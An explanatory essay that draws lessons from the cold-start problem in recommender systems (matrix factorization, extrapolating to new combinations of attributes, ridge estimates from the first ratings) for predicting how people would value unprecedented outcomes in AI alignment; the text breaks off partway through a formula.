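# Predicting how people would value unprecedented outcomes: lessons from the cold-start problem in recommender systems

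## Cold start in recommender systems and the problem of extrapolating values

A recommender system is software that predicts how much a person will like each of many items, such as films, songs or restaurants, and shows them the items it predicts they will like most. Most of these systems learn from records of what people liked before. A new item has no such record, which creates a cold-start problem. *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations* (Schein, Popescul and colleagues, 2002) defines this as the problem of recommending items that no one in the data has yet rated.

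AI safety researchers have run into a problem that looks much like cold start. An AI system that acts on people's behalf has to infer what they value from what they have said, done and chosen. A capable enough system will also be able to bring about outcomes for which there is no such evidence, and it will have to predict how people would value them. Recommender engineers have spent more than twenty years on a small version of this problem, in which they can check their predictions against what people later chose.

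### The ratings table

A recommender system's ratings can be laid out in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Each cell holds that person's rating of that item, if there is one, but almost all the cells are empty. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, announced a public competition and released more than 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by over 480,000 customers. Koren and Bell report in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* that 99% of the possible ratings were missing. The average film had 5,600 ratings, while the average customer had rated 208 films. People choose which films to rate, so the gaps are not random, and the choice is a clue to their tastes.

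A recommender system chooses films for people by predicting the ratings missing from a table of people and films. One standard method, which *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains in detail, gives each person and each film a vector, or short list of numbers. Each position in the vector stands for a latent factor, a dimension of taste that the system infers from patterns in the ratings without anyone naming it in advance. A film's numbers measure how much of each factor the film has, and a person's numbers measure how much that person likes each factor. To predict a rating, the system takes the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them position by position and adding up the products.

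Koren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented viewer called Gus and two factors, which we can label "escapist" and "geared toward males". Using made-up coordinates that fit their illustration, suppose Gus is at (1, 1). *Dumb and Dumber*, at (0.9, 0.7), gets 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, so Gus should rate it well above its average. *The Color Purple*, at (−0.8, −0.9), gets −1.7, so he should rate it well below its average. *Braveheart* is serious but geared toward males, at (−0.8, 0.9), and gets −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1, so he should rate it about average.

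Much of the variation in ratings has nothing to do with matching tastes. Some people are harsh and some films are widely liked, so the full prediction for person $u$ and item $i$ has four parts:

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i^{\top} p_u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_i$ is how far the item's ratings tend to be above or below that average, $b_u$ is the same for the person's ratings, and the last term is the dot product of the item's vector $q_i$ and the person's vector $p_u$. If the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to be rated 0.5 stars above it, and a critical viewer named Joe tends to rate films 0.3 stars below it, then Joe's estimated rating for *Titanic* is 3.9 stars before the dot product adjusts it for his taste.

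The system finds all these numbers by minimizing the squared errors on the known ratings plus a penalty on large values, which limits the influence of a few ratings. No known rating involves a new film's $b_i$ or $q_i$, so only the penalty affects them, and it is smallest when they are zero. Joe's predicted rating is then 3.7 − 0.3 = 3.4 stars for every new film, whether a war epic or a cartoon. In practice, many systems learn by going through the known ratings one at a time and adjusting the numbers slightly after each, in which case a new film keeps the arbitrary values it started with. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (2026) describes the vector of such an item as "either undefined or poorly estimated", and in an experiment in *Keeping the Index Open* (2026), a model of this kind ranked films whose ratings it had not been trained on about as well as chance would.

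### What a system must know before it can score an item

The failure is specific to one method of prediction, and other methods need different information. Burke's *Hybrid Recommender Systems* classifies recommenders by the data they need in advance and the input the person must supply. Burke lists five techniques, but three broad families are enough here.

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's reaction to an item from other people's reactions to the same item. The vector method above belongs to this family, and so does the older, simpler method of finding people who liked the same films as Joe and seeing what else they liked. A collaborative system needs no information about the item itself, so it could recommend *Saving Private Ryan* without any record that it is a war film, or a film at all. This is a strength because links can show up in people's choices that are missing from the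 items' features. In Burke's example, listeners who enjoy free jazz may also enjoy avant-garde classical music, even though the two kinds of record share no performers, instruments or repertoire. However, the system cannot predict reactions to an item until somebody has reacted to it.

A content-based recommender predicts a person's reaction to an item from the item's attributes, such as genre, text or price. It learns from the person's past ratings which attributes they tend to like, then looks for those attributes in the new item. It therefore needs a description of the item that includes whatever people care about. For the Music Genome Project, which supplies the internet radio service Pandora, a trained analyst scores each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, so a song can be recommended to the right listeners before any of them has heard it. Reactions to a film are harder to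 predict when the system has only the cast list and a plot summary, because the film itself is, as Burke puts it, "opaque to the system".

A knowledge-based recommender matches a person's stated needs to items through explicit rules or an explicit utility function, which scores each item by how well its features serve those needs. (Burke treats the utility function as a separate technique, but it requires similar knowledge about the item.) The system needs the item's features and some knowledge of what they are good for. Burke's restaurant recommender, Entree, contained the knowledge that a quiet place with an ocean view can meet a need for a romantic dinner. A restaurant that opened yesterday can satisfy that rule as well as an old one. *Knowledge-based recommender systems* (Uta, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024) lists cold start as a problem for collaborative and content-based recommenders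 but not for knowledge-based ones. It also notes that knowledge-based recommenders suit purchases people make rarely. Someone who buys a car every ten years may want something quite different the next time, so asking them works better than consulting the old record. However, experts have to write the rules in advance, and the system can't serve a need that no rule covers.

Many working systems are hybrids, which combine people's reactions with item attributes. A hybrid can rely on the attributes while an item is cold, meaning it has no recorded reactions, and shift towards the reactions as they accumulate and the item becomes warm.

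### New people, new items, new systems

"Cold start" covers several situations that call for different remedies. When a new person joins, one row of the table is empty, and the system can ask that person to rate a few familiar films. When a new item arrives, one column is empty. When a whole service is new, as with a start-up that has no purchase history, nearly the whole table is empty and there are no patterns to use. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2025) divides the field further, into nine tasks. Its most useful distinction is between normal cold start, where an item has fewer than some small number of reactions, and strict cold start, where it has none.

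The new-item case of the cold-start problem resembles the problem of extrapolating values. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) formally describes a system that has trained on a set of items, has a user's history, and must score items that were absent from training. The system may have extensive evidence about the user. An AI system with access to centuries of law, literature and argument would be in roughly the same position with humanity. It would have plenty of evidence about people but little about how they would value a particular outcome that has never happened.

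Empty columns can be common in practice. A researcher who tests a recommender by hiding random cells of the table will mostly hide ratings of items that other people have rated, so the problem hardly appears. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation* (2026) reports tests that used earlier reactions for training and later ones for testing. Across five public data sets covering shopping, news, films and restaurants, items with no reactions in the training period dominated the test. News and shopping catalogues turn over quickly, so the proportion won't carry over to other things people care about. But any system that predicts future reactions will encounter new items, and testing it on a random split can hide how badly it handles them.

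### Outcomes that nobody has judged

The cold-start problem has a counterpart in AI safety, which the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem. It is the problem of predicting a person's values about outcomes towards which they have never shown an attitude. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it, say by running away from one. An AI system that learned his values only from his behaviour would have no record of this one and would have to predict it.

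De Font-Reaulx states it a little more exactly. A value is a pair: an outcome and a number for how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it. All of a person's pairs together make up a function $V$. What the person manages to reveal is some part $S$ of $V$, and the AI system forms its own version, $V'$. Even if $V'$ matches $V$ perfectly everywhere in $S$, nothing follows about the outcomes outside $S$. The vector model has the same trouble, since it could reproduce every known rating without error and still give Joe 3.4 stars for each new film. Defining a value by how the person *would* judge the outcome also means that there is something for a prediction to be right or wrong about, as there is with a rating that has yet to come in. (De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do when the judgement rests on a false belief, as with a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless.)

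What people value seems too varied for a system to fill in the missing values with a formula, as it could if people valued things strictly in proportion to the pleasure they give. De Font-Reaulx's list includes burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and the proof of Fermat's last theorem. Statistical prediction can sometimes work despite this variety, and he grants that Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands he will enjoy. He doubts that this will scale, partly because many outcomes matter to a person for reasons too specific to their circumstances for other people's records to help, and partly because some outcomes have no precedent. For those, he writes, a statistical approach "will necessarily be inadequate".

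In de Font-Reaulx's Spotify example, the band is new to him, but it is not a cold item, because other people have played it and its column in the ratings table is well filled. The same is true of the scorpion, because plenty of people in hot countries have found one indoors and said how they felt about it. His harder cases are new technologies and novel catastrophes, where the whole column is empty. There he is right about collaborative filtering, but less clearly right about statistics in general, because a content-based recommender is also statistical and needs precedents only for an item's attributes. Whether people have already judged the attributes of an unprecedented catastrophe, and whether those judgements still hold when the attributes occur together or on a vastly larger scale, is an open question in each case. De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring new values from the reasons behind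 old ones, an approach closest to that of knowledge-based recommenders.

He argues that the stakes rise with the power of the system. Software that picks the next song only has to predict correctly which songs people will like. A system with more than human ability to change the world would also have to predict how people would value far-fetched disasters, which have the fewest precedents.

The AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman study a similar problem, which they call value extrapolation. It means extending what is known of a person's or group's values to situations outside those in which the values were learned. One difficulty is model splintering, the breakdown of a model's concepts when the world, or the model of the world, changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, explains this through the definition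 of death. Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped. That was easy to check, and everything else that mattered came with it, since the person never responded again and the brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI trained on the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors adopted a definition based on the brain, and they will have to change it again if medicine ever learns to rebuild brains.

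The example works because, as Franklin and colleagues argue, nearly every human concept outside mathematics is a label for a bundle of features that usually occur together. When they don't, it is no longer clear whether the label applies. Any value expressed in terms of that label then becomes ambiguous, as "prevent deaths" did once it could mean more than one thing.

An outcome can be new without any of this happening. A scorpion in the bedroom, for example, doesn't require us to revise "scorpion", "bedroom" or "pain". In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong places the cases on a continuum. At one end are questions with one obvious answer, such as whether a car painted a new colour is still a car. At the other end are changes of ontology, meaning changes in the basic kinds of thing we take the world to contain, where it may be quite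 unclear what to do. Recommender systems mostly deal with cases near the first end. When Koren and colleagues extend their model to cover change over time, they let a film's popularity and people's tastes drift, but they hold the film's own factors fixed, on the grounds that items, unlike humans, do not change. That assumption is reasonable for films, but it would have failed for the concept of death.

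### How the two problems line up

| In a recommender system | In predicting human values |
|---|---|
| Person | Person or group whose values the AI system should serve |
| Item | Outcome |
| Rating | Judgement of the outcome, in words or by choice |
| Attribute, such as genre or price | Morally relevant feature, such as pain or consent |
| Cold item | Outcome that nobody has yet judged |
| Attribute that no longer means what it did | Model splintering |

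The row on attributes is the most important and also the least certain. A new film's genre and cast are already in a catalogue, but no such catalogue exists for outcomes, and people who disagree about an outcome often disagree about which of its features matter. A method that does well on new films because the catalogue is good may therefore be of little use for predicting how people would value outcomes, while one that works with poor descriptions could be very useful.

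The practical task is the same in recommender systems and in extrapolating values. Someone predicting how people will value a new option has to work out how it is new, since familiar features in an odd combination are a much milder case than a concept that has splintered. They then need to connect the option to what people have already judged, using other people's first reactions, the option's attributes, or the needs and reasons people state. Next, they need to test their method on options that were new in the same way, with the outcomes held back. Only then can they decide whether to act on the prediction or ask people first.

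## Working out in what way an option is new

A prediction about a new option relies on what it shares with older ones. An option can be new in at least five ways, which the table below lists roughly from easiest to hardest to predict.

| How the option is new | Consumer example | Moral or political example |
|---|---|---|
| New item, familiar attributes | Another romantic comedy with well-known actors | A small rise in bus fares in a city that has raised them before |
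| New combination of familiar attributes | The first hospital comedy, after many hospital romances and school comedies | Selling a kidney, for people who have judged gifts of kidneys and sales of cars |
| Attribute value beyond the observed range | A phone at twice the highest price so far | A disaster that kills a billion people |
| Attribute never recorded | A film with smells | A treatment that alters the genes of the patient's descendants |
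| Existing concepts no longer apply | A film that software makes afresh for each viewer | "One person, one vote", if people could be copied |

An option's place in the table depends partly on the data. A hospital comedy is a new combination only for a system whose records lack one. It also depends on how we describe the option. We can describe the sale of a kidney as a combination of "sale" and "kidney", or as turning the body into a commodity, an attribute that no car sale or kidney gift ever had.

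Predicting reactions to another romantic comedy is an ordinary statistical problem. If the records contain plenty of items with nearly the same attributes, the system only has to assume that similar items get similar reactions. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, call this interpolation. They define extrapolation as any inference about cases outside what the data contain, and point out that it is impossible without extra assumptions. The cases in the other four rows of the table all need such assumptions.

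### A table with one cell missing

Suppose that a viewer rates school romance films 2 out of 10, school comedies 4 and hospital romances 3, and that nobody has yet made a hospital comedy.

| | Romance | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| School | 2 | 4 |
| Hospital | 3 | ? |

If a single latent factor explains these ratings, each rating is a number for the setting times a number for the genre. Switching from romance to comedy doubles the rating in a school from 2 to 4, so it must also double the rating in a hospital, and the missing rating is 2 × 3 = 6.

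*A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2012) describes how to fill larger one-factor tables by solving such equations one after another. This works only if the known cells connect all the rows and columns. To check this, we can draw a dot for each row and each column, and a line between a row and a column whenever we know the cell where they meet. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) shows that if the dots fall into separate groups with no line between them, at least two different one-factor tables fit the known cells. In a table of people and films, a cold item is a dot with no lines until someone rates it.

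Now suppose that the viewer also has feelings about jokes at the expense of sick people. Hospitals have sick people and comedies have jokes, but a school comedy has no sick people and a hospital romance has no jokes. We can give each setting and genre a second number for this factor. School becomes (2, 0), hospital (3, 1), romance (1, 0) and comedy (2, $s$), where $s$ is how much the viewer enjoys such jokes. The dot products still give 2, 4 and 3 for the known cells. The missing cell is now

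$$3 \times 2 + 1 \times s = 6 + s$$

A viewer who hates these jokes, with $s = -5$, would rate the film 1, and one who loves them, with $s = 3$, would rate it 9. Their ratings of all the earlier films would be identical, so the data can't be used to determine which rating a viewer would give this one.

### Which hidden factors the data cover

Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, work out when a prediction of this kind is possible in general. They assume that the expected rating $z$ for a pair of features $x$ and $y$, such as a setting and a genre, is a dot product of two vectors:

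$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x, y] = \langle f(x), g(y) \rangle$$

They then split the values of $x$ into two groups, and the values of $y$ likewise, which divides the table into four blocks:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} M_{11} & M_{12} \\ M_{21} & M_{22} \end{bmatrix}$$

The training data cover $M_{11}$, $M_{12}$ and $M_{21}$. The system has to predict $M_{22}$, whose settings and genres all appear in the training data, but never with each other.

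What makes this possible is a condition on the factors: any factor present in $M_{22}$ must also be present in $M_{11}$. More exactly, there must be some finite number $\kappa$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{group 2}}[f(x)f(x)^{\top}] \preceq \kappa \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{group 1}}[f(x)f(x)^{\top}]$$

and the same must hold for $g$ and $y$. In words, take any factor or mixture of factors. Its average squared amount in the second group may be at most $\kappa$ times its average squared amount in the first. Schools contain none of the sick-people factor and hospitals contain some, so no $\kappa$ is large enough and the condition fails. When the condition does hold, and the ratings contain no noise, the missing block follows from the other three as $M_{22} = M_{21} M_{11}^{+} M_{12}$. Here $M_{11}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which plays the part of $1/M_{11}$ for a whole block of numbers.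 For our one-factor table the formula gives 3 × ½ × 4 = 6.

The dot-product form isn't enough to predict the missing block, because we can write any table as dot products by giving each row its own factor. If the form were enough, as Simchowitz and colleagues remark, we could complete an entire finite table from a single entry. The missing block becomes predictable only when the number of factors is limited and the covered block contains them.

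Real ratings tend to have a few strong factors and many weaker ones. Earlier theory for gaps of this kind required either a fixed small number of factors or a sharp drop in strength after the main ones, but Simchowitz and colleagues allow the strength to fade gradually. Their error bound still gets worse as the model uses more factors, and worse again if the weakest of those factors is faint in $M_{11}$. So a factor can be present in the old data but too faint there to support a prediction about an option that has a lot of it.

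Kidney sales may well fail the condition. People approve of selling cars and of donating kidneys. Suppose they object to kidney sales because of the pressure on poor people to give up part of their bodies. We can't learn anything about that objection from either approval, because selling a car involves no body part and donating a kidney involves no payment.

### Adding up the attributes

A simpler assumption is that each attribute makes its own contribution to the rating, whatever the other attributes are. This gives an additive model, a sum of one function per attribute:

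$$\text{rating} = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

The functions can take any shape, so liking could rise with a film's length up to two hours and fall after that. But length must have the same effect on liking in a comedy as in a war epic.

For the school and hospital films, the additive model predicts 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, whereas the one-factor model predicted 6. The one-factor model is additive on a logarithmic scale, because taking logarithms turns products into sums. Whether two attributes interact therefore depends on the scale used, and three ratings are not enough to determine which scale is right.

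The same formula appears in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021), which studies the rules that advise judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on releasing people before trial. The rules were fixed, so people with the same risk factors always got the same recommendation, and nobody could observe what a different recommendation would have led to. In a worked example with two yes-or-no attributes, the additive formula fills in the value of a missing case. If the model can also include an interaction, a term that applies only when both attributes are present, that case could again take any value.

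If a model really is additive, it can predict many combinations from very little data. With ten attributes that an option either has or lacks, data on eleven options (one with none of the attributes and ten with one each) are enough to determine the predictions for all 1,024 combinations. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) extrapolates in a similar way with a model that generates data, going from a number of training environments proportional to the number of factors to exponentially many new ones. Additive models in general have guarantees for every combination of attribute values that have each occurred somewhere in the data. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), which reviews these results, warns that the additivity assumption may be quite restrictive.

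Laboratories can measure drugs singly and together, so drugs are a good test of how much interactions matter. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) trained models only on single drugs and tested them on combinations. On data for 38 cancer drugs, a neural-network additive model had a mean squared error of 1.675, against 1.045 for their own method, which allows interactions. On another dataset, with 101 drugs, the additive model had the lower error, 0.731 against 0.820. They scaled the responses by the standard deviation of the training data, so even the better model in the first test was typically off by about as much as the single-drug results varied.

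It may seem impossible to learn about interactions from single drugs at all. The method of Šola and colleagues relies on an assumption about random variation, which in the simplest case with two drugs looks like this:

$$Y = g(\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + h(\varepsilon))$$

The random term $\varepsilon$ is inside the curved function $g$, together with the doses. Roughly, an unusually fragile sample of cells responds to one drug as if it had already received some of the other. The spread of responses to a single drug therefore contains information about how $g$ behaves at values that would otherwise arise only in combinations. The method also requires the response to move in only one direction as $\varepsilon$ increases, and it has several more technical conditions. The neural network used in practice doesn't enforce all of these requirements. There is little reason to expect random variation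 in people's opinions to work this way.

### Interactions of a known kind

Interactions are less of a problem if we know which ones to expect. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) study models in which an option's attributes make hidden concepts more or less likely, and those concepts produce what we observe. They ask when two such models that agree about every option in the data must also agree about one that is not in the data.

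Their answer requires a fixed vector of attributes for each option. It also assumes that these attributes act additively on a logarithmic scale, here the logarithm of how much likelier each concept is under one option than under another. Any two models of this kind that fit the data then agree on every option whose vector is an affine combination of observed vectors, meaning a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1. Let school romance be (0, 0), school comedy (0, 1) and hospital romance (1, 0). Hospital comedy is then within reach, because

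$$(1, 1) = (0, 1) + (1, 0) - (0, 0)$$

and the weights 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1. This is the additive rule again, applied to probabilities instead of ratings. Now give each vector a third position for the interaction, which is 1 only when a film is both a comedy and set in a hospital. All three known films have 0 there, and no weighted sum of zeros can reach (1, 1, 1).

The remedy is to collect data on the combinations that might interact. Suppose there are ten attributes and only pairs of them interact. By a corollary in Yi and colleagues, we can then determine the values of all 1,024 options by observing 56 of them: the one with no attributes, the ten with one and the 45 with two. If triples can interact as well, we need to observe another 120. The analyst has to name the possible interactions in advance, and the data must include each of those combinations and every smaller combination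 within it.

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) finds a similar boundary for kernel models, which predict from similarity to known cases. Suppose children judge films by the animals in them and adults judge them by the plot. A system that has seen both audiences react to each animal and each plot can predict their reactions to a new combination of animal and plot by adding a term for audience and animal to a term for audience and plot. But if teenagers judge films as children do, and the system has never seen teenagers react to a film with a horse, inferring their reaction from the children's requires more than adding such terms, because the pair "teenagers and horse" is not in the data.

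For kidney sales, this suggests looking for cases that already combine payment with a part of the body. People sell their hair and, in some countries, their blood plasma, so there are opinions on record about such sales. Those opinions could reveal an interaction between payment and the body, but not one that arises only when the seller also has to undergo major surgery. If that three-way interaction exists and the models leave it out, they will all make similar wrong predictions.

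Many modern systems lack a catalogue of attributes and rely on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image or a text. Whether such a system can recognize a new combination depends on how the embedding is organized. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers a model that has been shown photographs of cats on people and is then shown one of a person on a cat. Suppose simple classifiers must work on every combination and give the same answers whichever suitable part of the data they were trained on. For yes-or-no concepts and a standard training method, the paper proves that the embedding must then be a sum of one part per concept, with different concepts varying at right angles to each other. Current vision models have this structure only partly, and those that come closer to it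 do better on unseen combinations. A recommender built on such embeddings could therefore misjudge a new combination because it misidentified the option.

### Beyond the observed range

Suppose phones have sold for up to £1,000, and people rate a £1,000 phone 6 out of 10. Within the observed range, each extra £100 has lowered the rating by between 0.1 and 0.4 points. Pfister and Bühlmann propose assuming that slopes outside the range are no more extreme than those inside it. A £1,500 phone would then get between 4 and 5.5, and a £2,000 phone between 2 and 5, so the bounds widen as the price moves further from the observed range.

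Most software gives a single number instead, which depends on the method used. In the experiments in *Progression* (2024), a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted a constant outside the training data, while a variant that fits local straight lines extended the trend in a straight line. A random forest would give a £20,000 phone the same rating as one near the top of the observed price range. The variant would do better here, but its predictions in the experiments were wrong when the true relationship was a curve.

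Pfister and Bühlmann sort the assumptions people use to extrapolate into three groups. Some fix the form of the whole relationship, such as a straight line. Others assume that a property, such as smoothness or a steady downward trend, continues beyond the data. The rest rely on a known mechanism, as when engineers use the law of gravity to plan a rocket launch. We know part of the mechanism for phone prices, since people can't spend money they don't have. We know much less about how people would value a disaster that kills a billion people. If someone thinks human extinction is far worse than a catastrophe with a few survivors, their valuation drops very steeply at the far end of the scale, and no past disaster could have revealed that drop.

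Bounds can still guide a decision. In the pre-trial study, Ben-Michael and colleagues look for the rule with the best worst-case result across all the models that fit the data, and they keep the existing rule unless a change improves on it even in the worst case. They could safely classify more of the people arrested as lower risk when they gave little weight to avoiding new violent crimes, but the method kept the existing rule when they gave this a lot of weight.

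### Attributes and concepts with no history

If no film has ever come with smells, we can't use viewers' records to distinguish those who would love this from those who would hate it. Yi and colleagues point out that in their own models, we can change the effect of an unseen attribute however we like without altering any prediction about the data we have, unless some assumption ties that attribute to the observed ones. The same is true of a recorded attribute that has never varied, such as language in a catalogue of films that are all in English. In the linear models that Ben-Michael and colleagues use for probabilities, an option that depends on such an attribute can get an uninformative bound, as wide as 0 to 1.

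The usual approach is to describe the new attribute in terms of old ones. For example, a treatment that alters the genes of the patient's descendants is hard to reverse and affects people who cannot consent, and people have judged both features in other settings. This turns an unrecorded attribute into a new combination of recorded ones, which is easier to handle, provided the description captures what people will care about.

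Redescribing a new option may not be possible when existing concepts stop applying to it. If software makes a film afresh for each viewing, two viewers haven't seen the same film, so it is unclear what their ratings refer to. If people could be copied, "one person, one vote" would no longer determine how many votes to count. The results above all assume that the attributes and concepts keep their meaning. The theory in Yi and colleagues also requires that any hidden concept possible under one option be possible under all options, and it doesn't cover changes that create or remove possibilities.

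### What the training data cannot settle

We can check some assumptions against the data. The data show which attribute values and combinations have occurred. If all four cells are known for some other pair of settings, say farms and offices, we can see whether the fourth is closer to the sum or to the product. The data can also show that the coverage condition of Simchowitz and colleagues fails, because explaining $M_{12}$ or $M_{21}$ may take factors that $M_{11}$ doesn't contain.

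But the covered blocks can never show that the condition holds, because we can always add a factor that contributes only in $M_{22}$, as the jokes about sick people did. They also can't show that attributes never seen together won't interact, or that a slope will continue past the end of the range. When Šola and colleagues were deciding how many interaction terms to include, single-drug data gave little sign of a wrong choice, which was easier to detect by testing on actual combinations. To support these assumptions, we need either knowledge from elsewhere or at least a few observations of the new kind. In our small table, we could estimate $s$ from one rating of a hospital comedy, but not from another thousand ratings of school comedies.

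## Predicting from other people's reactions, and collecting the first ones

Once somebody has rated a hospital comedy, collaborative filtering can use that rating to predict what other people will think of the film. How many ratings this takes, and whose ratings help most, depends on how the system learns its vectors.

### Learning the vectors

Matrix factorization, the vector method that gave Joe his predictions earlier, estimates a rating as $\mu + b_i + b_u + q_i^{\top} p_u$. To find all of these numbers except the overall average $\mu$, the system minimizes

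$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} \left(r_{ui} - \mu - b_i - b_u - q_i^{\top} p_u\right)^2 + \lambda \left( \sum_i \left(b_i^2 + \|q_i\|^2\right) + \sum_u \left(b_u^2 + \|p_u\|^2\right) \right)$$

The first sum is the squared error, and the rest is the penalty on large values. Without the penalty, a film with two ratings could get a very large vector that fits both perfectly and gives absurd predictions for everyone else. The constant $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. Engineers usually choose it by hiding some known ratings and seeing which value predicts them best.

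Because the model multiplies $q_i$ by $p_u$, there is no formula for the best values of both at once. Alternating least squares, one of two standard methods that Koren and colleagues describe, solves for one side at a time. It starts with arbitrary numbers for the people and finds the best numbers for the films, which is an ordinary regression with an exact solution. Then it holds the films' numbers fixed, solves for the people's, and repeats. No step can increase the total, so the numbers eventually settle, though not necessarily at the best overall solution.

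Alternating least squares is an old method by the field's standards, but it still performs well. *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (Rendle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) retested a version of it on four benchmarks where it had reportedly done poorly. With careful tuning, it beat each rival in at least half of the comparisons.

Each film's regression uses only that film's own ratings, so the numbers for a film with no ratings stay at zero even if going back and forth a hundred more times improves the people's vectors.

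### Three ratings of a new film

When the first ratings of a film arrive, the system doesn't have to relearn everything. The people's vectors rest on many earlier ratings, and one more would hardly move them. So the system can leave them alone and solve only the new film's regression. Anava, Karnin and colleagues (2014), in *Budget-Constrained Item Cold-Start Handling in Collaborative Filtering Recommenders via Optimal Design*, give the solution:

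$$\begin{pmatrix} b_i \\ q_i \end{pmatrix} = \left(\lambda I + \sum_{v} x_v x_v^{\top}\right)^{-1} \sum_{v} \left(r_{vi} - \mu - b_v\right) x_v, \qquad x_v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ p_v \end{pmatrix}$$

The sums run over the people who have rated the film. This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The bracket $r_{vi} - \mu - b_v$ is the gap between the rating a person gave and the one they would give a typical film. The 1 at the top of $x_v$ multiplies the film's general appeal, $b_i$.

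Suppose there are two factors, the average rating is 3.7 stars, $\lambda$ is 1, and three people have seen the film:

| Rater | Vector | Usual rating | Rating of this film | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 1) | 3.5 | 5 | +1.5 |
| Ben | (1, −1) | 4.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cara | (−1, 0) | 3.5 | 2 | −1.5 |

Filling in the formula gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} b_i \\ q_i \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 \\ 0.8 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

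The film is slightly less appealing than average overall, but it has a good deal of both factors. Joe, the critical viewer whose predicted rating was 3.4 stars for every new film, can now get a prediction that reflects his tastes. If his vector is (0.5, 1), his predicted rating is 3.4 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 4.1 stars. An equally critical viewer with the opposite tastes, at (−0.5, −1), has a predicted rating of 2.3 stars. The system can make both predictions without a description of the film and before either viewer has seen it.

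Without the penalty, the formula would fit the three ratings exactly and give Joe 4.3 stars. But three numbers can fit almost any three ratings exactly, even if Cara gave hers because she had a headache. The penalty makes the fit less close, so the fitted gaps for the three raters are 1.1, 0.1 and −1.0, while the real ones were 1.5, 0 and −1.5. As ratings accumulate, the sums in the formula grow while $\lambda$ stays the same, so the penalty matters less.

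### Ten ratings or a full description

An alternative to collecting ratings is to predict from a description of the film. Pilászy and Tikk (2009), in *Recommending new movies*, compared the two approaches on the films from the Netflix competition. They used matrix factorization to get a vector for each film, then fitted a linear transformation to approximate those vectors from the films' metadata. The transformation can produce a vector for a new film from its metadata alone. The method could handle 140,000 descriptive features, and its predictions were comparable in quality to those of collaborative filtering. But when they compared it with a simple predictor based on ratings, even ten ratings of a new film were more useful for prediction than its metadata.

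This is less surprising given how much a rating depends on whether the film is any good. Suppose, for illustration, that films' average ratings have a standard deviation of half a star, and that individual viewers' ratings have a standard deviation of one star around each film's average. The variance among viewers of the same film is then four times the variance of the films' averages. The best estimate from $n$ ratings accounts for a share $n/(n+4)$ of the variation between films, which for ten ratings is 71%. A description of the film would have to account for the same share to do as well. The genre, director and cast don't account for that much, since the same people make both good and dull thrillers.

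The number of ratings needed can be more or less than ten. GroupLens' *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult* studied the reverse problem, predicting how a new person would rate films that others had already rated. On most measures, the best algorithm needed two or three ratings from the person to beat a film's plain average, and at least four to beat an average adjusted for how generously the person rates. An algorithm that compares items with one another needed at least 13 to predict more accurately than the plain average, and was still less accurate than the adjusted average at 19. It takes more ratings to learn someone's particular tastes than to learn that they are a harsh critic. Similarly, it should take more ratings to learn which people a film particularly appeals to than to learn how good it is in general.

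Some later evidence is more favorable to metadata. In *Metadata Embeddings for User and Item Cold-start Recommendations*, a 2015 paper on a hybrid recommender called LightFM, a model that represented films only by their tags did almost as well as matrix factorization on films with plenty of ratings. But those tags came from MovieLens, a film recommendation site where viewers write them. A tag such as "predictable" records a viewer's reaction, so a film that nobody has seen won't have it.

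Systems in use today don't have to choose. Pinterest, an image-sharing service, predicts from an item's content and other background information what share of people will engage with it, and then blends that prediction with the record as it comes in. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, give the formula as

$$\hat r = \frac{\alpha N + e}{N + n}$$

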